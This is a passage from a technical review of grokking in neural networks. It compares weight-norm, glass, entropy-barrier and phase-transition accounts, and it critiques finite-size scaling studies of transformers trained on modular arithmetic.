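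A network that starts with a norm w₀ far above w_c quickly finds weights nearby that fit the training data. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the norm, as in Lyu and colleagues' theory, and the network reaches the zone after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

In a transformer trained on modular addition with p = 113, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/γ over about two orders of magnitude. The norm rose during memorization and later fell below its starting value. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

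Standard initial weights are usually small enough to avoid this delay. Liu and colleagues argue that modular addition is an exception because the required norm depends on the embeddings. The rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate cases when the embeddings are disordered, but only on the order of p when they are ordered. Learning the larger number of cases takes large weights, so the norm has to grow before it can shrink.

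### An optimizer that generalizes with large weights

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with an optimizer called WanD, which turns the sampling method into a training method. WanD estimates the entropy as a function of training loss only, so it does not need the test data. The estimate grows at losses the network has already visited, which pushes the network towards lower losses. The random kicks move the network among weight settings with similar losses, and it is most likely to end up where the volume is largest.

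On modular addition, WanD reached nearly perfect test accuracy in about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay after fitting the training data. AdamW needed about as many steps to generalize, so WanD must have removed the delay mainly by fitting the training set later, as slower cooling should. The norm under WanD kept growing, to about 175, nearly six times the value that had removed grokking under AdamW.

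This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a network must reach a small norm to generalize. The meaning of the large norm is less clear. A norm of 175 over roughly 200,000 weights corresponds to an average size of about 0.4 per weight. Random kicks act on every weight, including those that hardly affect the output, so much of this norm may not affect the network's answers.

In further runs, Zhang and colleagues combined WanD with AdamW because WanD was unstable near generalization. The combination learned x² + y almost three times as fast as AdamW alone. But the weight given to each optimizer depended on the current test accuracy, so these runs used test data during training and are not a fair comparison with an optimizer that uses only the training set.

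WanD also leaves open what sets the delay when a network does grok under AdamW. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first let small networks without normalization layers train freely on modular addition. For a given modulus and weight decay, the weight norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% as the training fraction rose from 0.30 to 0.65. They then held the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of this value throughout training. The networks grokked at every multiple from 0.85 to 1.15, but the time to grok was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time.

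Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by no more than about 15%, because the optimizer soon restored the norm. The exponent was about twice as large in a network with attention, and normalization layers altered the effect. The delay grew more slowly than the formula predicts when the norm was above about 1.25 times its natural value, so the formula cannot be extended to networks with very large weights.

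Observational studies fit this distinction between whether a network generalizes and how fast. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would grok (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared networks trained on two different amounts of data and found nearly the same norm curves despite clear differences in generalization. The norm is therefore important in controlling how fast a network groks under AdamW, but it does not determine whether the network has found a general solution.

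### Whether the maps rule out a first-order transition

Zhang and colleagues write that their results overturn the first-order account of Rubin and colleagues, although they add that the two groups studied different networks and data. The maps support the narrower claim that no barrier holds these transformers in memorization. The training also supports it, because, like that of Lyu and colleagues, it had no noise from small batches. But these results do not overturn the first-order account, because a first-order transition can produce the same kind of map.

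The continuous equilibrium curve is weak evidence because its horizontal axis is the training loss, which corresponds to energy. For example, freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C means removing about 334 kJ, and the share of ice grows steadily as the heat leaves. The average density jumps when plotted against temperature but changes continuously when plotted against energy. At any energy in between, the most probable state is a mixture of water and ice, so the entropy has a single peak there and no dip.

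The mixed phase in Rubin and colleagues' theory is such a mixture. Test accuracy, the order parameter in the maps, depends on the whole network's output, so it cannot show whether individual neurons have two separate states.

A map with two coordinates can also hide a barrier along a third. Suppose the memorizing networks found by AdamW occupy a region of volume e⁵⁰. A wall of high loss separates it from a much larger region, whose volume rises smoothly from e¹⁰⁰ at low test accuracy to e²⁰⁰ at high test accuracy. The map adds the two volumes, and the smaller region changes the total by only about two parts in 10²². The entropy therefore appears to rise steadily from 100 to 200, even though a network in the smaller region would have to cross the wall to reach high test accuracy.

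The same problem arises in glasses. Berthier and colleagues show two snapshots of a simulated liquid that look alike, although the liquid flows 10¹² times more slowly in one than in the other. In the mean-field theory of glasses, the free energy shows a second minimum only when plotted against the similarity between two configurations drawn at random. A comparable measurement for grokking would be the similarity in weights or internal activity between pairs of networks with the same training loss.

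The result also depends on which networks the entropy counts. Zhang and colleagues count all settings within their bounds equally, whereas Rubin and colleagues' theory favours small weights, as weight decay does. With so many weights, this makes a large difference. If 200,000 weights vary freely between −b and b, nearly all of the volume has a norm within a fraction of a percent of 258b. The bounds therefore largely determine the norm of the equilibrium networks, and wider bounds could change the balance between memorization and generalization. In the experiment with a norm of 30, a different restriction did produce a different map.

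Finally, all the maps are for p = 67, which Zhang and colleagues chose to save computing time. Their equilibrium curve follows the maximum of the entropy. Unlike an average, this maximum can jump in a finite system, so the curve's continuity is somewhat informative. But a barrier can be too low to see in a small system. With 67 units, the barrier in the worked example at the start would change the entropy by only about 0.7. They varied the width of the network only in the experiment where fixing the norm had already removed grokking.

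Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic and did not test the tasks used by Rubin and colleagues. They also leave open how explicit regularization interacts with glassy behaviour, and describe WanD as a proof of concept that is sensitive to its settings.

### Signs of a glass that remain to be measured

Slow movement towards equilibrium is not unique to glass. Physicists look for more specific signs, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure three of the main ones:

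- **Dependence on the cooling rate.** A liquid that cools more slowly ends up closer to equilibrium. In a network, one could lower the temperature of noisy training at different rates and compare test accuracies at the same training loss. WanD is not a clean test because it changes the whole training method.
- **Two-time correlations.** These compare the state of the system at a waiting time t_w with its state a further time t later. At equilibrium, the result depends only on t.
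- **Ageing.** In a glass, the result also depends on t_w, because the material changes more slowly the longer it has already waited.

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) measured some of these signs in networks trained on images by tracking how far the weights moved after different waiting times. The networks aged while the training loss was falling. Once it approached zero, ageing stopped and the weights wandered along the bottom of the loss landscape. The slowing seemed to come from a growing number of flat directions, and there was no sign that the networks had to cross large barriers. Networks with too few weights to fit their data behaved much more like a typical glass.

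Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, made a broader comparison with about 10,000 networks, most of them trained to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. After ordinary training, they switched to Langevin dynamics and measured the share of weights that stayed within a small distance of their earlier values. They studied three groups:

| Network | Weight decay | Ageing at low temperature |
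|---|---|---|
| Too small to fit all the data | no | yes |
| Equally small | yes | yes, and stronger |
| Large enough to fit all the data | no | no |

At low temperature, the weights in all three groups split into a more mobile and a less mobile population, as particles do in a glass. But the networks lacked two defining features of a glass. Their relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and their weights showed no caging, the temporary trapping of a particle by its neighbours. Kerr Winter and Janssen conclude that the networks have no clear glass phase.

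These results neither confirm nor refute the glass account of grokking. Kerr Winter and Janssen did not measure ageing in networks that, like the standard grokking network, have far more weights than training examples and also use weight decay. Their networks also did not grok. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same measurements to grokking, but finding ageing would not be enough to confirm the glass account, because weight decay by itself can look like ageing. A weight that shrinks as e^(−γt) takes longer and longer to move a given distance. It would be useful to compare networks that grok with similar networks that do not, and to check whether the slowdown ends when test accuracy rises.

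### Grokking as an entropy-driven reaction

Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, also attributes generalization to entropy but gives a different reason for the delay. In a network with many spare weights, the settings that fit the training data perfectly form a connected surface with narrow ravines and wide valleys. The network reaches this surface when it memorizes the data. Noise then moves it randomly along the surface until it reaches a wide valley, where Kozyrev expects the general solution to lie.

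He compares the search to a chemical reaction. According to Eyring's formula, the rate of a reaction is proportional to

e^(−(F₁ − F₀)/T),

where F₀ is the free energy of the starting state and F₁ that of the transition state, through which the reaction must pass. The loss is zero everywhere on the surface, so the two free energies differ only through entropy, and the time to generalize is proportional to e^(S₀ − S₁). The delay is long because the starting region is large and the passage out of it is small, which is an entropy barrier. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier, although their maps could have hidden a narrow passage just as they could have hidden a wall.

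Kozyrev uses this formula to explain why more data shortens the delay. He assumes that each new training example removes the same fraction of the starting region but hardly changes the transition state, so the delay falls exponentially with the number of examples. The small size of the measured effect is a problem for this assumption. In Power and colleagues' experiment with rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data, or 144 examples, lengthened the delay by 40–50%, which is only about 0.3% per example. A memorizing network gets a new example right about once in 120 tries, so each example should shrink the starting region about 120-fold. The transition state must therefore shrink almost as much, and the theory would have to explain the small difference between the two.

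A second argument compares how far gradient descent and a random walk travel. The distance is proportional to the number of steps for gradient descent, but to its square root for a random walk. If memorization by gradient descent and grokking by random walk cover similar distances, grokking should take the square of the number of steps needed for memorization. This matches Power and colleagues' best-known run, where memorization took 1,000 steps and grokking took 1,000,000. However, the match requires random steps about as long as gradient descent steps. With random steps one tenth as long, the search would take 100 times longer. A random walk also needs noise, so it cannot explain networks that grok when every step uses the whole training set. For those networks, the slow drift described in the previous section is more plausible.

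## Finite-size tests on modular addition

A barrier, a nearly flat direction or a slow drift can each delay generalization in a network of one size, but these explanations predict different behaviour in larger systems. Bi and colleagues looked for such differences by training more than 20,000 transformers on modular arithmetic and applying finite-size scaling, which physicists use to infer the behaviour of an infinite system from finite ones.

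### From sharpening to the order of the transition

They ask four questions in a fixed order. A negative answer to any of the first three would count against a phase transition.

1. Does the order parameter change more steeply with the training fraction f in larger systems?
2. Do the curves of a second quantity, the Binder cumulant, cross at the same f for every size?
3. Do the differences between runs keep growing with size, or do they level off?
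4. If there is a transition, is it first-order or continuous?

The Binder cumulant is

U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets stand for an average over repeated measurements. It is 2/3 if m always has the same value, and 0 if m follows a bell curve centred on zero. Multiplying every m by the same factor does not change U₄, because the factor cancels.

This property makes U₄ useful for finding a continuous transition. At the transition, changing the size rescales m but keeps the shape of its distribution. U₄ depends only on that shape, so its curves for different sizes cross at that point.

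At a first-order transition, U₄ has a minimum. Suppose that a magnet is ordered in a share w of the measurements, with m = ±M, and disordered in the rest, with m close to zero. Then ⟨m²⟩ = wM² and ⟨m⁴⟩ = wM⁴, so

U₄ = 1 − 1/(3w),

which is negative if w is below one third. In a larger magnet, m lies closer to zero in the disordered phase, and the minimum becomes deeper. Canossa (2026), in *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction*, found such deepening minima in two models of magnets, along with two separate peaks in the distribution of energy. For a continuous transition, Canossa expects one peak and a single crossing. The absence of a crossing can indicate a crossover.

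### An order parameter inside the network

Bi and colleagues wanted to measure the network's internal organization instead of its accuracy. They give the network up to 7,600 pairs from outside the training set and record the activity of its last hidden layer, which is a list of 128 numbers per pair. They then calculate how much the activity varies along 128 perpendicular directions. These variances, v₁ to v₁₂₈ from largest to smallest, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The order parameter is the head–tail contrast,

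m = ln[(v₁ + … + v₅)/(v₆ + … + v₁₂₈)].

The value of m is 0 if the top five directions contain half of the variance, 2.2 if they contain 90%, and −3.2 if all 128 directions vary equally. The circuit for modular addition concentrates activity on a few waves, so m should rise as the network comes to rely on the circuit. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, m does not require researchers to know that the network uses waves.

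For the third question, they use a susceptibility,

χ = (number of seeds) × (variance of m across seeds).

The modulus p serves as the system size. All the tests use the same two-layer transformer, with a width of 128 and layer normalization, which rescales the activations before each block. Training ran for up to 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1 and batches of 512 examples.

The first sweep covered addition, subtraction and multiplication, using 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination. A second sweep covered only addition, using six moduli from 149 to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds each.

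### Results

In the first sweep, m rose more steeply with f at larger moduli, as a phase transition requires. The table gives the other results for addition.

| Measurement | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction f at which the U₄ curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of unlimited over saturating growth of χ (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U₄, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
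| Two peaks in the distribution across seeds | – | none |

AIC is a score for comparing how well formulas fit the same data, and a difference above 10 normally counts as strong support for the better formula. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first sweep, with crossings near 0.465 and 0.431 and AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7.

Bi and colleagues conclude that the data favour a phase transition over a smooth crossover but do not establish its order. The first sweep somewhat favours a continuous transition. In the second, U₄ became negative at the two largest moduli, which suggests a first-order transition, but the seeds did not form two groups.

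They could not extract critical exponents either. Their estimates of 1/ν, the exponent that sets how fast the transition window narrows with size, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared. Between p = 53 and p = 397, the window would narrow by a factor of 2.7 if the exponent were 0.5 and by a factor of 420 if it were 3. The moduli span only a factor of 7.5, which is too narrow a range to separate a power law from corrections that fade with size.

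### What makes the cumulant negative

Bi and colleagues treat m as always positive in their networks, which limits how U₄ can become negative. Suppose that every value of m² lies between a and b. Then (m² − a)(b − m²) is never negative, and taking its average gives

⟨m⁴⟩ ≤ (a + b)⟨m²⟩ − ab.

Dividing by ⟨m²⟩² and choosing the ⟨m²⟩ that makes the right-hand side largest gives

⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩² ≤ (a + b)²/(4ab).

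U₄ is negative only if the left-hand side exceeds 3. This requires b/a > 5 + 2√6 ≈ 9.9, so the largest m must be more than √9.9 ≈ 3.15 times the smallest. The extrapolated value of −0.67 would require a factor of at least 4.2.

A single unusual seed can make U₄ negative. If 49 seeds have m = 1 and one has m = 4, U₄ is −0.20, compared with 0.67 without the exception. A distribution with one peak and a long tail can also make U₄ negative. For an exponential distribution, ⟨m²⟩ = 2 and ⟨m⁴⟩ = 24 in suitable units, so U₄ = 1 − 24/12 = −1.

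Two equally large groups of seeds, by contrast, can never bring U₄ below one third, no matter how far apart they are. If the seeds fall into two narrow groups, U₄ is negative only when the group with the larger m contains less than a third of them. Bi and colleagues used two tests to look for two groups. One requires roughly equal numbers of seeds on both sides of a gap, so it would reject any two groups that could produce a negative U₄. The other, which smooths the distribution and counts its peaks, does not have this problem and also found only one peak. The negative values are therefore better evidence of a few seeds with unusually large m than of two coexisting phases.

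The extrapolation adds uncertainty. The team fitted a straight line to the lowest U₄ for each modulus against 1/p to estimate its value at infinite p. The two sweeps should give the same limit, but their estimates differ by about 3.5 times their combined error if the quoted errors are standard errors. The first sweep has no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, so it could easily have missed a narrow minimum near 0.42. The second sweep's result depends mainly on two moduli with negative U₄.

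### The position of zero

Adding a constant to m changes U₄, even though it does not change how much the seeds differ. Suppose that 45 seeds have m = 1 and five have m = 4:

| Constant added | 45 seeds | 5 seeds | U₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3 | −2.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 0.59 |

The last row corresponds to an equally natural definition of m, which compares the average variance of the top five directions with the average of the other 123, instead of comparing the totals. This definition would increase every m by ln(123/5) ≈ 3.2 and make the same data look much less like a first-order transition.

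The crossing test has the same weakness. It assumes that changing the size multiplies m by a factor, which cancels in U₄. If the ratio inside the logarithm grew by such a factor instead, m would gain an added term, which does not cancel. Subtracting the average across seeds from m would remove the dependence on the zero point, but it would also change what the cumulant measures.

*Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) makes a similar adjustment in a simulation of players on a grid who either cooperate or defect. The order parameter, the share of cooperators, can be exactly zero, which leaves U₄ undefined, so Saif and Gade added 0.001 to every value. Doubling this constant would make the deepest possible minimum in U₄ about four times shallower. But they also had other evidence for a first-order transition, because the share of cooperators jumped and the simulation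 got stuck in long-lived metastable states. Bi and colleagues do not report comparable independent evidence.

The cutoff of five directions is another choice that moves the zero. Each frequency in the modular addition circuit takes up two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Suppose that a network's activity consists only of such waves and all have equal strength. The contrast then depends on how many frequencies the network uses:

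| Frequencies | m with the top 3 directions | m with the top 5 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 4 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | −0.85 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.10 | −0.34 |

The five main transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed each used three to five frequencies, and all generalized. In this simplified picture, networks with three and four frequencies differ in m by a factor of 3.15, just enough to allow a negative U₄. A wide spread in m could therefore come from networks that all solve the task but use different numbers of frequencies. Plotting each seed's m against its test accuracy would show whether the spread instead comes from a mix of memorizing and generalizing networks.

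Bi and colleagues repeated their analysis with other cutoffs. The top three directions gave the same conclusions as the top five, but the top ten separated the leading directions from the rest less clearly. This is evidence that their conclusions hold under one change of definition, but it does not show which cutoff, if any, puts zero in the right place.

### The evidence from crossings and fluctuations

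Curves measured with only 50 seeds are noisy and can cross by chance. Bi and colleagues selected the main cluster of crossings and averaged over it. In the first sweep, the fractions ranged from 0.15 to 0.80 and the selected crossings had a spread of 0.057, so the selected crossings were clearly concentrated.

The second sweep is less convincing than its smaller spread suggests, because its fractions range only from 0.36 to 0.46. Crossings scattered evenly over this interval would have an average of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.029, not far from the reported 0.418 and 0.019. Shuffling the moduli among the curves before selecting the crossings, as a control, would show how much of the agreement comes from the selection and the narrow range.

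The susceptibility χ is also defined differently. In physics, it is usually the variance of m multiplied by the volume of the system. Bi and colleagues multiply by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so their χ grows only if the variance grows. But the scaling argument behind the crossing test implies that the variance shrinks with size or stays the same at a continuous transition. At a first-order transition between two states with fixed values of m, the variance would level off.

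The observed growth must therefore mean that m varies more between networks at larger moduli. Since m has no upper limit, the gap in m between disordered and well-organized networks may just widen as p grows. Dividing the variance by the square of that gap would separate this effect from a real growth in fluctuations.

Their comparison also covers only one form of saturation, 1 − e^(−bp). This curve never rises faster than in proportion to p, so data that initially rise faster will favour a power law, even if they level off later. For example, p²/(p² + 500²) approaches 1 for large p, but if χ followed this curve exactly at the six moduli of the second sweep, the same AIC comparison would favour a power law by more than 20, compared with the reported 16.8. The test rejects one kind of crossover, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge, but others remain possible.

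### What else changes with the modulus

A larger modulus also brings more training examples. At f = 0.4, the training set has about 1,100 pairs for p = 53 and 63,000 for p = 397, so 40,000 steps of training use each pair about 18,000 times in the first case and 325 times in the second. In both cases, 40,000 steps is long compared with the 2,000 that weight decay alone needs to shrink the weights by 63%. It is unclear whether the number of steps or the number of repetitions per pair matters more near the threshold. The width also stays at 128, so the number of answers grows from less than half the width to three times it. Bi and colleagues warn that the network's capacity could become the limiting factor at still larger moduli.

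*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* varies the number of possible answers, M, while keeping the number of possible inputs fixed. Its transformer, with 11,856 parameters, learns (a·b + c·d) mod M, where the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, so there are 10,000 possible inputs for every M. The share needed for training rose from about 10% for M = 7 to between 20% and 40% for M = 10, with only three to five seeds per setting. In a related task with three inputs, all networks succeeded at 60% coverage for M up to 8, but only half did for M = 9 and 30% of them did for M = 10. This pattern did not hold at 30% coverage, where no network succeeded for M = 5 and all ten did for M = 6.

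More answers can thus raise the required training fraction if the number of inputs stays fixed. In ordinary modular addition, the number of examples also grows with p, which could offset or outweigh this increase. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized without delay at f = 0.2 for p = 401, far below the crossing at about 0.4 that Bi and colleagues found. That crossing therefore depends on Bi and colleagues' training setup, and there is no general reason to expect it to stay constant as p grows.

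Another limitation is that all 50 seeds for a given modulus and fraction share one training set. Some random sets of pairs are probably more helpful than others, especially when the sets are small. A lucky set would improve all 50 networks, and averaging over seeds would not reveal this. Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, trained networks on 50 random datasets. Doing the same for modular addition would show how far the crossing moves between training sets, and whether networks form two groups when the data vary too.

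### Whether late measurements describe the final state

To measure the final state, Bi and colleagues average m over the last 40 checkpoints, which cover 1,000 steps. A run can end early only after the network has grokked, trained for another 5,000 steps and kept m nearly constant over 20 checkpoints. These precautions are sensible, but a network that has not grokked by step 40,000 is measured in its current state, even if it would have grokked later. Near the threshold, where delays are longest, the differences between seeds could partly reflect which networks finished in time. Their map for p = 113 supports this concern, because the boundary of the grokking region shifts with weight decay, whereas the threshold in the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues hardly depended on it.

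Internal structure can also keep changing after accuracy settles. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained networks on addition and multiplication with p = 59 for 200,000 steps and tracked the effective rank of the embeddings. If the embeddings spread equally over r directions and no others, their effective rank is r. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, the effective rank when test accuracy first reached 90% was 3–5 times its final value. It kept falling for at least 10,000 more steps, about as long as the network had taken to grok.

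A snapshot taken at the moment of grokking can miss the difference that researchers want to measure. Truong trained networks with the weight norm held at different values. At two neighbouring values, the embeddings had ranks of 46 and 48 when the networks grokked. With further training, the rank of 46 fell only to 42, while the rank of 48 fell to 12.

The effect was smaller in a transformer without layer normalization, where the rank at grokking was typically 1.3–1.5 times the final value. Adding layer normalization delayed the compression, reducing the share completed by grokking from 87% to 25%, although this comparison used few seeds. Bi and colleagues' transformer has layer normalization, so it may still be changing 5,000 steps after it groks.

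Their stability rule might not detect this. It requires the standard deviation of m over 20 checkpoints to stay below 0.02, which allows a steady drift of about 0.07 in 500 steps. At that rate, m would change by 1.4 in 10,000 steps. A temporary plateau would also satisfy the rule. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, the rank settled near 22 after grokking and later collapsed to about 4.

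The lag varies between setups, so waiting 5,000 steps may be enough for some networks. In the transformers of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), compression usually began while test accuracy was already rising and was fastest about 900 steps after the paper's marker for the onset of grokking. But Truong measured the weights of the embeddings, whereas m describes the activity of the last hidden layer. Continuing some of Bi and colleagues' runs would show directly whether the crossing point and the negative U₄ values stay the same.

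### Boundaries in weight decay

Other large sweeps varied weight decay, and it is similarly uncertain what longer training would have done. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained four-layer transformers on half of the addition table for p = 97, drawing a new split for each seed. An S-shaped curve fitted to the share of networks that grokked across 210 runs put the boundary at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). By a weight decay of 0.1, nearly all networks grokked. At 10, training failed and all attention heads showed the same pattern.

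The boundary depends on the architecture. Verma found it at 0.0511 for an MLP, 0.0365 for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input step by step) and 0.0144 for Mamba, a newer one. The boundary can also depend on training time, as the apparent thresholds in the training fraction can, and Verma states it for a fixed amount of training.

Above the boundary, Verma fitted a power law to the time to grok and obtained an exponent of 0.757. This is not yet a critical exponent, because the fit used only four groups of runs, and even the lowest weight decay, 0.1, is more than six times the boundary value of 0.0158. The reported times fall from 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 to 83 at 2. These two end points alone give an exponent of 0.81 if weight decay is measured from the boundary and 0.86 if it is measured from zero, so the times give little evidence of where the boundary lies.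 Verma leaves the comparison with known types of phase transition to future finite-size studies.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* covers more settings, with 384 combinations of task, width N, training fraction f, learning rate η and weight decay γ. The networks have two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, with one seed per combination. Of the 384 runs, 28 diverged and 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. A fit to the successful runs gives

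time to grok ∝ N^(−0.27) f^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) γ^(−0.64).

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Doubling the training fraction shortens the time by a factor of about four. Doubling the width shortens it by a factor of only 1.2, though this estimate is based on three widths. The optimizer shrinks the weights by a fraction ηγ at each step, so if this shrinking alone set the time, the exponents of η and γ would both be −1.

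This formula has no threshold, because it gives a finite time for any positive training fraction. Under the formula, reducing the training fraction from 30% to 25% would lengthen the wait by 45%. In Power and colleagues' permutation task, the same reduction lengthened it by a factor of five to eight. The lowest fraction in the sweep was 30%, so the fit mostly describes networks trained on plenty of data.

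The paper also conjectures that the memorizing state is stable below a weight decay of about 1. Over 95% of the networks grokked at that value, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But only 59 of the completed runs failed in total, so most networks below the proposed boundary must also have grokked, which a stable memorizing state would have prevented.

In the much smaller transformer of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, the same weight decay had the opposite effect. None of the networks grokked addition modulo 10 at a weight decay of 1, compared with 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01 and 90% at 0.1. Here "grokked" means reaching 70% accuracy on unseen sums, and test accuracy did not lag far behind training accuracy. Even so, the result shows that a weight decay suited to one network can prevent another from learning.

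The same paper shows how unreliable a single run can be near a boundary. Going from one CPU thread to four changes only the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding errors. This reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the number that grokked only rose from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU reversed 19 of 100 outcomes and changed the total from 86 to 85. Near a threshold, the share of successful seeds is therefore much more reproducible than the result for any one seed. This is a reason to prefer designs with many seeds per setting, such as that of Bi and colleagues, over maps with one run at each point.

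## What the accounts share and where they conflict

Researchers agree that test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy, but they have studied the delay in very different systems. The table compares them. In the sixth column, "none" means the account does not rely on any quantity becoming large.

| Account and study | Network | Training | Control parameter | Order parameter | Taken to be large | Claim |
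|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order: Rubin and colleagues, cubic teacher | one hidden layer, S-shaped neurons | noisy, to equilibrium | noise, data or width | a neuron's overlap with the teacher | inputs d, with width N and examples n | first-order, with a mixed phase |
| First-order: Rubin and colleagues, modular addition | one hidden layer, squaring neurons | none; equations for equilibrium | noise | squared wave amplitude in a neuron | modulus p, with N ∝ p⁴ | first-order, with a mixed phase |
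| First-order: Ersoy and Wiesner | linear, two hidden layers | small batches | weight decay | number of learned features | none | first-order; noise ends the delay |
| Critical: Žunkovič and Ilievski | linear classifier | gradient descent | training time | test error | test set | second-order |
| Critical: Beck and colleagues | linear classifier | gradient descent | d/n | final test accuracy | d and n | critical point at d/n = ½ |
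| Critical: Wang, XOR | one hidden layer | gradient descent | training time | cascade exponent D | number of parameters | self-organized criticality |
| Circuit: Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | with weight decay | training time | restricted and excluded loss | none | gradual growth, then cleanup |
| Circuit efficiency: Varma and colleagues | one-layer transformer | with weight decay | number of examples | test accuracy | none | a threshold of unstated order |
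| Glass: Zhang and colleagues | one-layer transformer | AdamW, compared with equilibrium | training loss | test accuracy | none | slow relaxation, no phase transition |
| Finite-size test: Bi and colleagues | two-layer transformer | AdamW | training fraction f | head–tail contrast | p, at a fixed width of 128 | a transition of unknown order |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that grokking experiments usually have no built-in infinite-size limit, so researchers have to choose what to enlarge. It also recommends an order parameter other than the metric the theory is meant to explain. Four of the ten rows use that metric, test accuracy or test error, as their order parameter.

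### Finite width and finite task size

Bi and colleagues write that the accounts lack a common finite-width test. Their own experiment does not supply one, because it keeps the width fixed and enlarges the modulus p. They reject p² as a measure of size because it is only the number of examples, and they use prime moduli so that every task has the same algebraic structure. This makes p a reasonable measure of task size.

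The modular theory of Rubin and colleagues needs both quantities to grow. The strength of the reward for learning relative to weight decay is

u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴),

where σ² is the noise and σ_a² sets the variance of the output weights. To compare networks of different sizes at the same point relative to the transition, one must keep u constant.

The mean-field approximation also requires σ_a² to shrink. Dividing σ_a² and σ² by the same factor χ preserves their ratio, so the predictions of a fixed-kernel network don't change. But it multiplies σ_a²/σ⁴ by χ, so N has to grow in proportion to χp². In the published limit, χ grows as p², which gives N ∝ p⁴.

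When p increases from 97 to 397, p² grows by a factor of 16.8. The width must grow as p⁴, a factor of about 280, while σ² and σ_a² fall by the same factor that p² grows. The fourth power depends on how fast the noise shrinks. With fixed noise and output variance, N ∝ p² would keep u constant, but the mean-field approximation would not become exact.

This limit is hard to reach in practice. The solved example has 1,000 neurons at p = 401, and the equivalent network at p = 97 would have between three and four neurons. A network equivalent to one with 1,000 neurons at p = 97 would need about 290,000 at p = 401.

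If p grows at a fixed width and noise level, u grows as p². In this theory, a larger modulus then moves the network towards the learned phase, and the threshold in σ² rises in proportion to p. A rough extension to training on a fraction f of the pairs multiplies the reward by f², so the threshold in f would fall as 1/p, from 0.40 at p = 97 to about 0.10 at p = 397. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift in their crossing point with p. This mismatch does not refute the theory, because the extension ignores the chance differences between training sets that make memorization possible, and Bi and colleagues used a different network, a transformer. It does show that an experiment at fixed width cannot replace a test of the limit N ∝ p⁴.

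In the theory, the modulus p multiplies the action of each neuron, so a larger p makes the switch between unspecialized and specialized neurons sharper. A larger width N makes the average over neurons more precise. Each neuron still switches smoothly if N grows at fixed p and u, so the change remains a crossover. If only p grows, each neuron switches sharply, but the mean-field approximation may fail because there are too few neurons.

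A direct test could use small moduli. If a network has 500 neurons at p = 23, the rule N ∝ p⁴ requires about 1,650 at p = 31, 5,050 at p = 41 and 8,700 at p = 47. Repeating the test with 500 neurons at every modulus would show how much the result depends on the choice of limit. Wang takes yet another limit, increasing the number of parameters while the XOR task keeps its four examples.

### When the first-order and glass accounts conflict

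The first-order and glass accounts do not directly contradict each other because they describe different ensembles, meaning collections of networks with a probability for each network. Rubin and colleagues fix the noise level and favour small weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues fix the training loss.

A map at fixed loss can hide a barrier that appears at fixed temperature. At temperature T, the logarithm of a state's probability is S − E/T plus a constant, where S is its entropy and E its total loss. Suppose that the most common networks have the following values:

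| E | S | S − E/T at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Entropy rises steadily with loss, but at T = 1 the middle state is about 22,000 times less probable than either of the other two. Applying this conversion to the measured maps would show whether they have a similar dip in probability. Including weight decay would require a map that also records the weight norm.

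Even the converted map could not reveal two groups of neurons within each network. If each of 1,000 neurons independently has a 10% chance of being specialized, networks will have about 100 specialized neurons, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The distribution of this number across seeds has a single peak, even though the neurons in each network form two groups. Feedback through the error would make the distribution narrower.

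Bi and colleagues found a single peak in the distribution across seeds, which is evidence against two coexisting groups of networks. But the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe would also produce a single peak, so testing for it requires looking at individual neurons.

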